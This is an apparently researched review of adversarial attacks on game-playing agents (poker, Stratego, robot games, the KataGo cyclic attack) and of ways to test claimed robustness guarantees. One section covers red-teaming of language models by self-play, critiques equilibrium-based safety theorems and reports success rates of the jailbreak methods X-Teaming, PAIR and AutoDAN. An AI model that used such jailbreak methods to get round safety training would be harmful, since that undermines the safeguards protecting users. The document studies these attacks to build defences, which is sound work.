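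*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary policy-gradient methods already contain enough regularisation. PPO, for example, usually includes an entropy bonus that rewards random behaviour, which acts much like a penalty for moving away from a uniform policy. PPO also limits the size of its updates.

One paper presents software that computes exact best responses in five games with 6 million to 27 million information sets. One game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, and the others are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Earlier papers had mostly measured exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc hold'em and relied on matches between programs in larger ones.

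Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 sets of training parameters with three random seeds, then repeated the best five sets with ten new seeds. They did 7,000 runs in total, each lasting 10 million steps. The score was the average of the two players' exploitabilities.

Three policy-gradient methods, PPO, phasic policy gradient and magnetic mirror descent, performed best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD sometimes matched them but were usually worse. PSRO did badly in three games but found an exact equilibrium in some runs of one version of Hex, where the first player has a deterministic winning policy. ESCHER, a neural version of counterfactual regret minimisation, was uncompetitive in every game.

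Performance depended heavily on the strength of the entropy bonus. The best average results came from coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven widely used libraries ranged from 0 to 0.01. These low defaults may explain why PPO looked so weak in earlier comparisons.

Even the better methods remained substantially exploitable. In a check on their implementation of magnetic mirror descent, Rudolph and colleagues report an approximate exploitability of about 0.14 in one version of tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in one version of Hex. In a game without draws, an average loss of 0.14 means the opponent wins 57% of games. Discounted CFR, which stores a table instead of training a network, reached about 0.0004 and 0.001 in the same two games after 512 iterations. A table is still much better for games where it fits in memory.

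Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the question. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only one of the dozens of PSRO variants. All the algorithms also seemed to keep improving beyond 10 million steps, so a longer comparison might rank them differently.

### The AlphaStar league

DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, learned to play the real-time strategy game StarCraft II in a league, a growing population of agents with different training goals. The main agents played against themselves and against saved copies of league members, more often against those that beat them. Main exploiters trained to beat the current main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses across the whole league. Playing against saved copies made the main agents less likely to forget how to beat old strategies, and the exploiters provided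 rough best responses to current strategies.

AlphaStar's design borrows from two algorithms with convergence proofs. Rudolph and colleagues cite it as a neural variant of fictitious play, while Zhang and Sandholm cite it as an application of PSRO. Neither proof applies to AlphaStar, because its exploiters were not exact best responses and the deployed agent was a single network instead of an average or an equilibrium mixture of the league.

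AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. That result measures its strength against people who mostly had not studied it. The exploiter agents did search for its weaknesses, but their results give only a lower bound on its exploitability. Nobody can compute a best response in StarCraft II, so we don't know how much they missed.

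### Stratego from 2022 to 2026

*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimates that Stratego has 10^535 states. DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, used a neural version of R-NaD without search. According to *Stratego Master*, a news summary of the work, DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against other programs and 84% against human experts on the Gravon platform, where it ranked third.

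DeepMind (2022) wrote that DeepNash's style of play "converges to a Nash equilibrium" and is therefore very hard to exploit, and cited its ranking as evidence. The convergence theory applies to R-NaD, DeepNash's learning algorithm, with exact updates. DeepMind instead trained a network for a fixed number of steps before each change of reference policy, and stopped when the reference network no longer changed. This doesn't prove that the network reached an equilibrium, because it can also stop changing when training is stuck. Rudolph and colleagues, who surveyed how earlier papers evaluated their algorithms, list no exact exploitability figure for the DeepNash paper.

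Ataraxos overtook DeepNash at about 1/500 of the computing cost. Sokota and colleagues trained it for one week on 16 graphics processors, for a few thousand dollars in total. Ataraxos learns through regularised self-play, starting with strong regularisation and large updates and reducing both over time. When they reduced the regularisation too quickly, the policy lost most of its randomness, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit.

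Ataraxos also searches before each move. One network generates plausible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces, and another plays out the candidate moves from each. The program then makes one more regularised update to its policy for that decision. The guesses about hidden pieces come from self-play, so they could be wrong against an opponent who arranges pieces very differently. To help the network handle such opponents, Sokota and colleagues used dropout, which randomly disables parts of it during training.

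In 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and received extra money for every win or draw. The match tested robustness better than a ladder ranking, because he was trying to exploit a fixed policy. But 20 games are very few when researchers usually train an attacker for millions of steps, and Go programs that beat the best humans have still lost to trained attackers, so the exploitability of Ataraxos remains unknown.

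Related methods have since produced a similar result in Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with plain policy-gradient self-play for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The humans' wins don't necessarily reveal flaws in the agent, since an equilibrium policy guarantees only the average result.

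### Equilibrium claims for language models

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language model safety. An attacker writes a prompt intended to draw out a harmful answer, and a defender responds. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one network in both roles, a method they call Self-RedTeam. A reward model gives the defender −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. By their Theorem 1, *if* the two policies converge to a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt has a reward of at least 0, so the reward model judges it safe.

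The proof assumes that refusing to answer is always safe and gives the defender a payoff of 0. Suppose some prompt drew an unsafe answer from the equilibrium defender. An attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so its original strategy could not have been an equilibrium strategy.

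This argument works if the defender gives a fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually sample their answers, and the proof then limits only the average reward. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best answer, with a reward of 0. On another prompt, the defender could give an unsafe answer worth -1 30% of the time and a safe answer worth 1 otherwise. The defender's average reward on that prompt is 0.4, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it, and the pair is still an equilibrium.

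*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap with a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Theorem 3.2 states that if every prompt has a refusal or other fallback with a reward of at least 0, then every answer the defender gives with positive probability in such an equilibrium also has a reward of at least 0. The proof is short because an optimal answer can't score below the fallback. The equilibrium condition is almost as demanding as the conclusion, since it already requires the defender to choose a highest-scoring answer to every possible prompt.

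The rewards used in training complicate both theorems. Both methods give h for a harmless answer and −h for a harmful one. To discourage models from refusing everything, they also add f for deciding correctly whether to refuse and subtract f for deciding wrongly. A harmful answer to a benign request then scores f − h, so a score of at least 0 implies harmlessness only if h is greater than f.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also add rewards for correct formatting and for keeping the original request's intent. They treat these as constraints on the policies and say that Theorem 1 still applies unchanged. But the proof uses a defender that refuses everything, and one of the constraints forbids the defender from refusing benign requests. The proof would instead need a permitted defender that refuses harmful prompts and safely answers benign ones. The guarantee would also cover only attackers who satisfy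 the constraints.

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Liu, Jiang and colleagues state in their appendix that their theorem is "not a guarantee of convergence to" an equilibrium. Wen and colleagues call exact computation "generally intractable" for language models and approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also trains a model against an adaptive attacker, and keeps the attacker to test other models.

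Self-RedTeam's own tests suggest that its defenders were far from the equilibrium in the theorem. During training, the defender's rate of harmless answers levelled off near 100%. New attacks still worked on the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters:

| Attack method | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming, over several turns | 76% | 66% |
| PAIR, which refines a prompt repeatedly | 21.8% | 10.8% |
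| AutoDAN, which evolves prompts | 17.0% | 10.5% |

These tests used judges other than the reward model, so they don't directly measure the theorem's conclusion. They do show that the attacker in training missed many prompts that other methods could find.

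## Testing a defended agent by training attackers against it

Most agents for large games have no certificate, or one that rests on assumptions nobody has checked. A tester can still learn a lot about such an agent by attacking it, and can sometimes disprove a claimed guarantee.

### Lower and upper bounds

Suppose a developer claims that policy p guarantees an expected payoff of at least c, and a tester trains an attacker q̂ against it. If the claim is true, then:

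c ≤ min_q V(p, q) ≤ V(p, q̂)

The certificate gives the left inequality, and the right inequality holds for every legal opponent. Exploitability is therefore between v − V(p, q̂) and v − c. A better attacker raises the lower bound, but reducing the upper bound requires a better proof.

If the agent's payoff against q̂ falls below c by more than sampling error can explain, either the proof is wrong or the game violates one of the proof's assumptions. Failed attacks don't establish the guarantee, however many attackers are trained.

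These bounds require v, which is unknown in most large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, avoid this by attacking the agent in both seats and adding the attackers' winnings. The two players' values cancel, so the total is a lower bound on the sum of the two exploitabilities. In Kuhn poker, an agent that acts at random loses up to 0.417 a game as player 1 and up to 0.5 as player 2. The sum of its exploitabilities is therefore 0.917, which the tester can calculate without knowing the game's value to player 1, −1/18.

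### Exact best responses

An exact best response is the strongest test because its result is both a lower and an upper bound on the agent's exploitability. For Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues could compute one in 30 microseconds, while their learned approximation took 150 seconds. Limit hold'em is close to the largest game where the exact calculation is feasible.

Matches against other strong agents are a poor substitute for training an attacker. Moravčík and colleagues report no discernible relationship in limit hold'em between an agent's match results and its exploitability. In Leduc poker, Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with A2C, an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm, and played it against a near-equilibrium policy from CFR+. The CFR+ policy won an average of 0.72 a game, but a best response would have won 2.39. The match revealed only 30% of the agent's weakness because an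 equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit its opponent.

### Local best response in poker

No-limit hold'em is too large for computing an exact best response. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response (LBR), an attacker that looks only one action ahead. LBR keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the agent might hold. After each action by the agent, LBR updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using how likely the agent was to take that action with each hand.

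LBR then compares its options on the assumption that the agent may fold at once, but that otherwise neither player will bet again. Suppose the pot is 10, there is no bet to call, and LBR would win 40% of showdowns. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. Now suppose a bet of 10 would make the agent fold 60% of the time, and LBR would win 25% of showdowns against the remaining hands. Betting is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10) = 5

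So LBR bets. Its assumption about later betting is usually wrong, but its moves are legal, so its average winnings are still a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

Lisý and Bowling tested four programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table gives LBR's winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand. In the rows that mention the last two rounds, LBR only checked or called before those rounds.

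| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, every program could lose more than 3,180, while a player who folds every hand loses 750. Yet margins of less than 24 separated the best programs in the 2016 competition. Slumbot beat Act1 in that competition, although LBR won less against Act1 than against Slumbot.

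LBR's winnings depended heavily on the attack's settings. When it could use all 56 bet sizes from the start, it won only 619 against Hyperborean 2013, about an eighth of what it won by waiting. It bet too much early on, when it had little information about the agent's hand. A tester who had tried only this version would have badly underestimated the agent's weakness.

A fifth program produced an even more misleading result. It distinguished every possible hand but considered only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and go all in. LBR lost 536 against it when limited to the same four actions, although a full best response with those actions would have won 90. When allowed 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, LBR won 2,403.

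### Learned best responses with search

LBR's assumption about later betting is specific to poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network and a deeper search, so that the same method works in many games. For each decision, their attacker does the following:

1. Draw the agent's hidden cards at random, with the exact probabilities implied by its policy and its actions so far.
2. Run one simulation of Monte Carlo tree search from that position, using the agent's policy for its moves and the network's estimate where the simulation stops.
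3. Repeat steps 1 and 2, 800 times in the poker experiments, and choose a move according to the number of visits.

The network trains on the results, as in AlphaZero. Step 1 matters because an attacker that searched with the agent's actual cards would be cheating, so its winnings would not be a lower bound.

In Leduc poker, this attacker found 93% of the A2C agent's exploitability. Timbers and colleagues also compared it with LBR in a larger poker game, using simple strategies whose exploitability they could calculate. These are the total losses over both seats, in big blinds:

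| Agent's strategy | Learned best response | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.33 |
| Random | 8.71 | 5.69 | 8.80 |

LBR did better against the agent that always calls, because that agent behaves exactly as LBR assumes. Neither method is always stronger, so a tester should run both and keep the higher bound. Timbers and colleagues call the game no-limit in their text and limit in their table. The figures fit limit poker better, since Lisý and Bowling estimate that always calling loses about 50 big blinds a hand in no-limit.

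In chess, Timbers and colleagues attacked several versions of an AlphaZero-style agent they had trained themselves. The attacker beat the version from 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps or later. They suspect that the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The result can't show whether those versions were robust or simply too strong for an untrained attacker. In Go, their attacker won by exploiting how the program scored the end of the game, in positions human players would have counted as wins for the program. A tester should look at how an attacker wins before deciding how much the weakness matters.

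The method takes a lot of computing power, using 64 specialised processors for play and four for learning over one day. It also has to list every hidden situation the agent could be in, which is impossible in a game like Stratego.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need to search the game tree or know the agent's action probabilities, so testers can use one in robot games and StarCraft II. The usual baseline is the PPO attack by Gleave and colleagues, which rewards the attacker only for winning. Later attacks change either the objective or what the attacker can observe.

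*Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also rewards the attacker for changing what the victim does. The attacker learns an approximate model of the victim and uses it to predict how the victim's action would differ without the attacker's influence. This difference gets more weight when the victim appears to be paying attention to the attacker. The attacker needs access to the victim's observations and actions but not its network. Its average win rate was 60% in simulated robot games and 100% in Pong, compared with 50% and 90% for the PPO attack. In the robot games, it reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training iterations, while the PPO attack took 20 million.

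The 2021 attack by Guo and colleagues is designed for games that are not zero-sum. It maximises the attacker's expected reward minus the victim's, so the attacker must see the victim's rewards. In a zero-sum game this difference is twice the attacker's own expected reward, so the best policies are the same as when maximising that reward alone. In StarCraft II, however, players also receive intermediate rewards, which an attacker can collect without harming the victim. There the new objective raised the attacker's win rate from 31% to 98%. A tester checking a guaranteed floor should still report the victim's own payoff, because the floor applies to that payoff, not to the difference.

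Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022), in *Imitating Opponent to Win*, combine this objective with a second network that learns to imitate the victim. The attacker receives the imitator's prediction of the victim's next action as an extra input. In an enhanced version, the imitator also learns to play well against the attacker. Bui and colleagues played 1,000 games for each entry below, which gives the attacker's win rate, followed in brackets by its rate of wins and ties together:

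| Game | Ordinary opponent | PPO attack | Reward difference | Enhanced imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick-And-Defend | 28% (29%) | 48% (49%) | 80% (80%) | 89% (90%) |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 38% (38%) | 56% (56%) | 68% (68%) | 67% (67%) |
| Sumo-Humans | 7% (7%) | 22% (61%) | 36% (77%) | 72% (87%) |
| Sumo-Ants | 39% (56%) | 10% (41%) | 2% (81%) | 3% (80%) |

Imitation helped greatly in Sumo-Humans but not in You-Shall-Not-Pass. In Sumo-Ants, the newer attackers learned to force ties and rarely won. Scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the ordinary opponent averages −0.05 there and the imitation attacker −0.17. So the ordinary opponent gives the best lower bound of the four, and a tester should always include it in the comparison.

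An attacker can also read the victim's internal state. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave attackers in a simulated football game various combinations of the victim's action probabilities, its estimate of how well it was doing, and the activations in the last layer of its network. On average over 20 victims, the attackers that saw the activations did as well after 5 million training steps as an ordinary attacker did after 50 million. Casper and colleagues argue that this method favours the defender, because developers have access to their agent's internals and most attackers don't.

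Giving the attacker access to the victim's internals can invalidate the lower bound in games with hidden information. A poker agent's activations depend on its cards, so an attacker that reads them has information no legal opponent would have. In the football game, both players see the whole state, so an opponent with a copy of the victim's network could compute the activations itself.

Some attacks change the rules of the game instead. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), the attacker removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. In a version of Leduc poker with 40 cards, a trained victim lost an average of 3.00 a hand under this attack, compared with 0.63 when actions disappeared at random and 0.09 with no interference. Such a result is consistent with an equilibrium guarantee, which covers every opponent policy in the original game but not changes to its rules.

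### A test protocol

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested defended Go programs by freezing each one and training new attackers against it. Their procedure, with some additional checks, can be used for other games:

1. State the claim before testing, including the guaranteed payoff, the opponents it covers and the amount of search the agent will use.
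2. Freeze the defended policy and all its settings.
3. Play it against its original training opponent and every known attacker.
4. Train new attackers from several starting points, such as random weights, an old attacker, an early checkpoint of that attacker and a copy of the original training opponent.
5. Let every attacker continue training against the defended policy itself.
6. Repeat the tests with different amounts of search for the victim.
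7. Run the same attacks on an undefended version of the agent.
8. Choose the best attacker, then measure its results in new games.
9. Report the training compute of the attackers and the defence, including attacks that failed.

An attacker's starting point affects which weaknesses it finds. A previously trained attacker has already learned one way to win, so further training tends to produce variations on it. Tseng and colleagues therefore started some attackers from an early checkpoint, before the original attacker had learned its final strategy. One of these attackers found a different kind of exploit.

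Step 5 separates a defence against one attack from a more general defence. The defended agent has trained against the old attacker, so the old attacker must also train against the defended agent. If the attacker can't win at all, the tester can start with an easier victim, such as the same agent with less search, and increase the difficulty as the attacker improves. This avoids the problem that Timbers and colleagues suspect in chess.

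Steps 3 and 7 check the quality of the attacks. If an attack also fails against the undefended agent, its failure against the defended one is weak evidence that the defence works. An attack may also be weaker than the original training opponent, as happened in the tests of PATROL.

An attack's compute can usefully be compared with either all of the defended agent's training or only the part that added the defence. One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers took 1,401 GPU-days to train, including 164 for its starting checkpoint. The defended program took 28,296 GPU-days, of which 21,681 went into training the original program before the defence began. The attack therefore used 5% as much compute as building the whole agent, and 21% as much as the 6,615 GPU-days spent adding the defence.

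### What the number of games can establish

Suppose a defended agent plays 300 games against an attacker and loses none. If its true loss rate were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a defended agent plays 300 games against an attacker and loses none, its loss rate against that attacker is below about 1% with 95% confidence. With no losses, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of games, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 games. A single loss in 300 games raises the bound to about 1.6%. Tseng and colleagues report two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals, which apply the same reasoning in both directions and would give an upper limit of 1.2% for no losses in 300 games.

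The games must be independent. If both programs are deterministic and always start from the same position, all 300 games are identical and count as one. The tester must then vary the starting positions or the random draws, and the bound applies to the average over those variations.

If ten attackers each play 300 games and none wins, the 1% bound holds for each attacker separately. For all ten bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a simple correction raises each to about 1.8%. Neither figure applies to an eleventh attacker, because the ten are not a random sample of possible opponents, and the training runs may not have come close to finding the most dangerous policy.

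Refuting a guarantee takes much less evidence than confirming one. Suppose a developer claims a loss rate of at most 10% against every opponent, and one attacker wins 50 of 300 games. With 95% confidence, the agent's loss rate against that attacker is above 13%, which contradicts the claim. The tester must select the attacker before it plays these 300 games, because the best score among many attackers partly reflects luck.

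Games with large and variable payoffs need bigger samples. In no-limit poker, Lisý and Bowling played 100,000 hands, each once from each seat, and the confidence interval for Act1's largest loss was still ±122 thousandths of a big blind.

### Three definitions of robustness

Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability is all or nothing in games like Go and chess, so a strong program with one losing line scores no better than a program that always resigns. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three other definitions, each of which can distinguish between these programs.

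*Human robustness* compares the agent's mistakes with those a person would make. The definition uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the agent's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The agent is human-robust if the observer can find no moments at which this person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. The observer chooses the moments because a person might not recognise the danger in advance, but the person gets no other help. "Intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons, such as a beginner capturing stones that the opponent could not have saved anyway.

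A human-robust agent can still lose to a stronger player, as long as a person could not have done better in its place. Tseng and colleagues exclude artificial opponents from the definition, such as one that resigns whenever it detects a human move, because every agent would fail if they were included.

An agent's *training-compute robustness* at level p is the least compute needed to train an attacker that beats it in at least a fraction 1 − p of games, using no more compute per move than the agent does. At the 10% level, the attacker must win 90% of games. The training compute of any successful attacker is only an upper bound, because another attacker might succeed with less. The agent's own training compute is an upper bound at the 50% level, since a copy of the agent would win half its games against the original. If the attacker can take the agent's weights, the robustness at that level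 is zero.

The required win rate should be clearly higher than the attacker could expect if both sides played perfectly. In matching pennies, for example, an untrained attacker wins half the rounds against a fair coin, so the fair coin's robustness at the 50% level is also zero, even though nobody can exploit it.

*Inference-compute robustness* measures how quickly the agent's win rate against an attacker rises as the agent gets more compute per move. For a set of attackers, the measure is the slowest of these rises. Tseng and colleagues compare this rate with how quickly the agent improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If extra search helps much less against the attacker than against the copy, the agent is not correcting its mistakes effectively.

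Different attackers can get very different results against the same agent. One attacker's win rate against a defended Go program fell from 81% to 4% when the program's search rose from 512 to 4,096 visits. Another attacker won 59% of games against the same program at 4,096 visits and still won 42% at 65,536.

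## What adversarial training has achieved in robot games and Go

Some of the most thorough tests of adversarial training have used simulated robot games and Go. In both, agents learned to beat the attackers they trained against but lost to new ones.

### Robot games

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million time steps. They trained each attacker for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, in about eight hours on four processor cores.

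The clearest result came from You-Shall-Not-Pass, where a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games against the runner. The adversarial policy won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of the blocker's position with a fixed value. This blinded runner lost 78% of games to the ordinary blocker but won 99% against the adversarial one. The attack therefore worked through the runner's observations, not physical obstruction. Strange behaviour alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games. Activity in the runner's network was also even less typical of normal play against the adversarial blocker than against a random opponent.

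In Sumo-Humans, a robot that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The attacker won 62% of games against a second victim and 45% against a third, less often than ordinary opponents did.

Gleave and colleagues then retrained two versions of the runner, one against only the attacker and the other against either the attacker or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. Both versions cut the attacker's win rate to about 10%. But the first could no longer compete against the ordinary blocker, and the second lost to that blocker in 57% of games, up from just under half.

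New attackers trained against the retrained runners won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner, and they beat the original runner too. They won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Retraining had therefore removed one kind of attack, in which the runner falls over without contact. Gleave and colleagues thought that more retraining might protect against a wider range of attackers.

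One proposed defence is a form of population-based training, in which developers keep adding new agents to a pool and each agent trains for a long time against a fixed opponent. Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave tested a population defence in 2022, in two games with simpler observations. Attackers needed more training steps to beat an agent that had trained against a population, and larger populations gave more protection. However, the defence doesn't guarantee the agent any minimum result.

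### The attack on KataGo

The robots were clumsy compared with people, so their weaknesses might have come from poor play in general. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu that plays far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, and its strongest network in 2022 took over 15,000 GPU-days to train. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 search visits per move.

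The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against earlier, weaker KataGo networks that used little search, so that it had some chance of winning, then raised the difficulty as it improved.

The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. The attacker induced KataGo to pass too early, in positions that counted as losses under the computer rules KataGo had trained with. After only 20.4 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while other moves could still change the result. The patched program was about as strong as before, but when they repeated the attack against it, they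 found a more serious weakness.

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Adjacent stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the new attack, known as the cyclic attack. It has four stages:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it.
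2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures all of it at once.

KataGo could save the ring at many points but doesn't. Its network still predicts a win many moves after the ring can no longer be saved.

The cyclic attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, and its training used less than 14% as much compute as KataGo's. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72%. Since the attacker loses to amateurs, its wins come from a specific flaw in KataGo. The attacker also beat other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts have learned to play the same attack without a computer's help.

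### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo partly on self-play games that started from positions with cyclic groups. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent.

The defence worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo's May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games against it, even without search. Tseng and colleagues found that a defended network never lost to it. But when they trained the attacker further against the defended network, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This extra training used 8% as much compute as the defence.

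The introduction to their paper gives the 92% without saying how much KataGo searched, which makes a large difference. The table gives results at stated levels of search, including two from *Beyond the Board* (2024), the researchers' own summary of the work. Each defended network faced an attacker that had trained further against it:

| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
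| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

All of these attackers used rings, but the rings varied in position, size and shape. Against the May 2023 network, the ring moved from the corner of the board to the middle of one side. In February 2024, David Wu added positions from the latest attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that induced a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of games against the May 2024 network.

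The win rates may have risen because the attackers improved, not because KataGo got weaker. The last two attackers were further-trained versions of the one that had faced the May 2023 network, and a better attacker might have beaten that network more often too. The 17.5% comes from 7 wins in 40 games, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between 7% and 33%.

Another attacker found a weakness that didn't involve a ring, known as the "gift attack". KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then tries to recapture, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier position. The attacker uses the delay to rescue a group that had looked dead, and this turns the game around. The gift attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as its victim. Extra search was more effective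 against it than against the cyclic attacks.

Tseng and colleagues find the mistake strange, because KataGo trained under the superko rule and its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The rule rarely affects ordinary games, so self-play may have provided too little training signal for the network to learn this exception.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's defence relied on people to collect dangerous positions. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by training a victim and an attacker in turn. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic attacker, then repeated two steps for nine rounds:

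1. Retrain the victim until its win rate stops rising, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest in self-play.
2. Train the attacker against the new victim until it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or uses up its compute budget.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the attacker it trained on. It could usually still beat earlier attackers because its training data included games from every round. The victims therefore avoided the cycling that alternating training can cause in matching pennies.

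New attackers still succeeded. The last attacker won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the victim. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker that had never played the intermediate victims. It used less than 5% of the final victim's compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, or 13% with its own search switched off.

These attackers all used rings too, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the attacker's stones inside them. To people, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how difficult the attack is to stop, but a victim that had learned to handle one variant often failed against the next.

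The defence did make attacks harder. The fresh attacker rarely won when the victim used 4,096 visits, and more training stopped improving its results. Another new attacker, which started from the finished cyclic attacker, also failed at high visit counts. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat undefended KataGo at those visit counts.

Rounds 5, 6 and 8 looked more successful than they were. The attackers from those rounds did badly against the victims they trained on, but the final attacker beat all three victims even when the victims searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, and that those victims were no more robust than the final one.

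The procedure resembles Liu and colleagues' two-timescale training in that most of the effort goes into training the attacker. In Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. But Liu and colleagues' convergence theorem doesn't apply here, because the victim changed a lot in each round and the attackers weren't best responses.

### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer combines information only from nearby points, so information takes many layers to travel around a large ring. David Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on larger groups.

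Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which every layer can relate any part of the board to any other. Training took 563 GPU-days. They estimate that the program plays at the level of top human players when its search uses 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

The transformer was still vulnerable. After further training against it, the cyclic attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits. Convolution therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They also cite another team's hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some cyclic positions.

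### Explanations and proposed remedies

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. If neither side has learned to attack a ring, the agent can learn a way of judging groups that works in almost every game but fails badly on rings.

In Go Magic's March 2026 interview article *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu describes a useful rule of thumb in Go that can fail when a group loops back on itself. An eye is an empty point that a group encloses, and an opponent can't capture a group with two real eyes. Under the rule, an eye is false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a loop, two eyes that look false may still keep the group alive. Loops are rare in self-play, and Wu thinks KataGo's network applies patterns from ordinary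 groups to them.

Adversarial training makes loops less rare in the training games, but it can't easily cover all their forms. The result of a fight between groups depends on how many empty points are next to each group, which of those points they share and how large their eyes are. A third or fourth group may also be involved. David Wu says that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples across many of these combinations.

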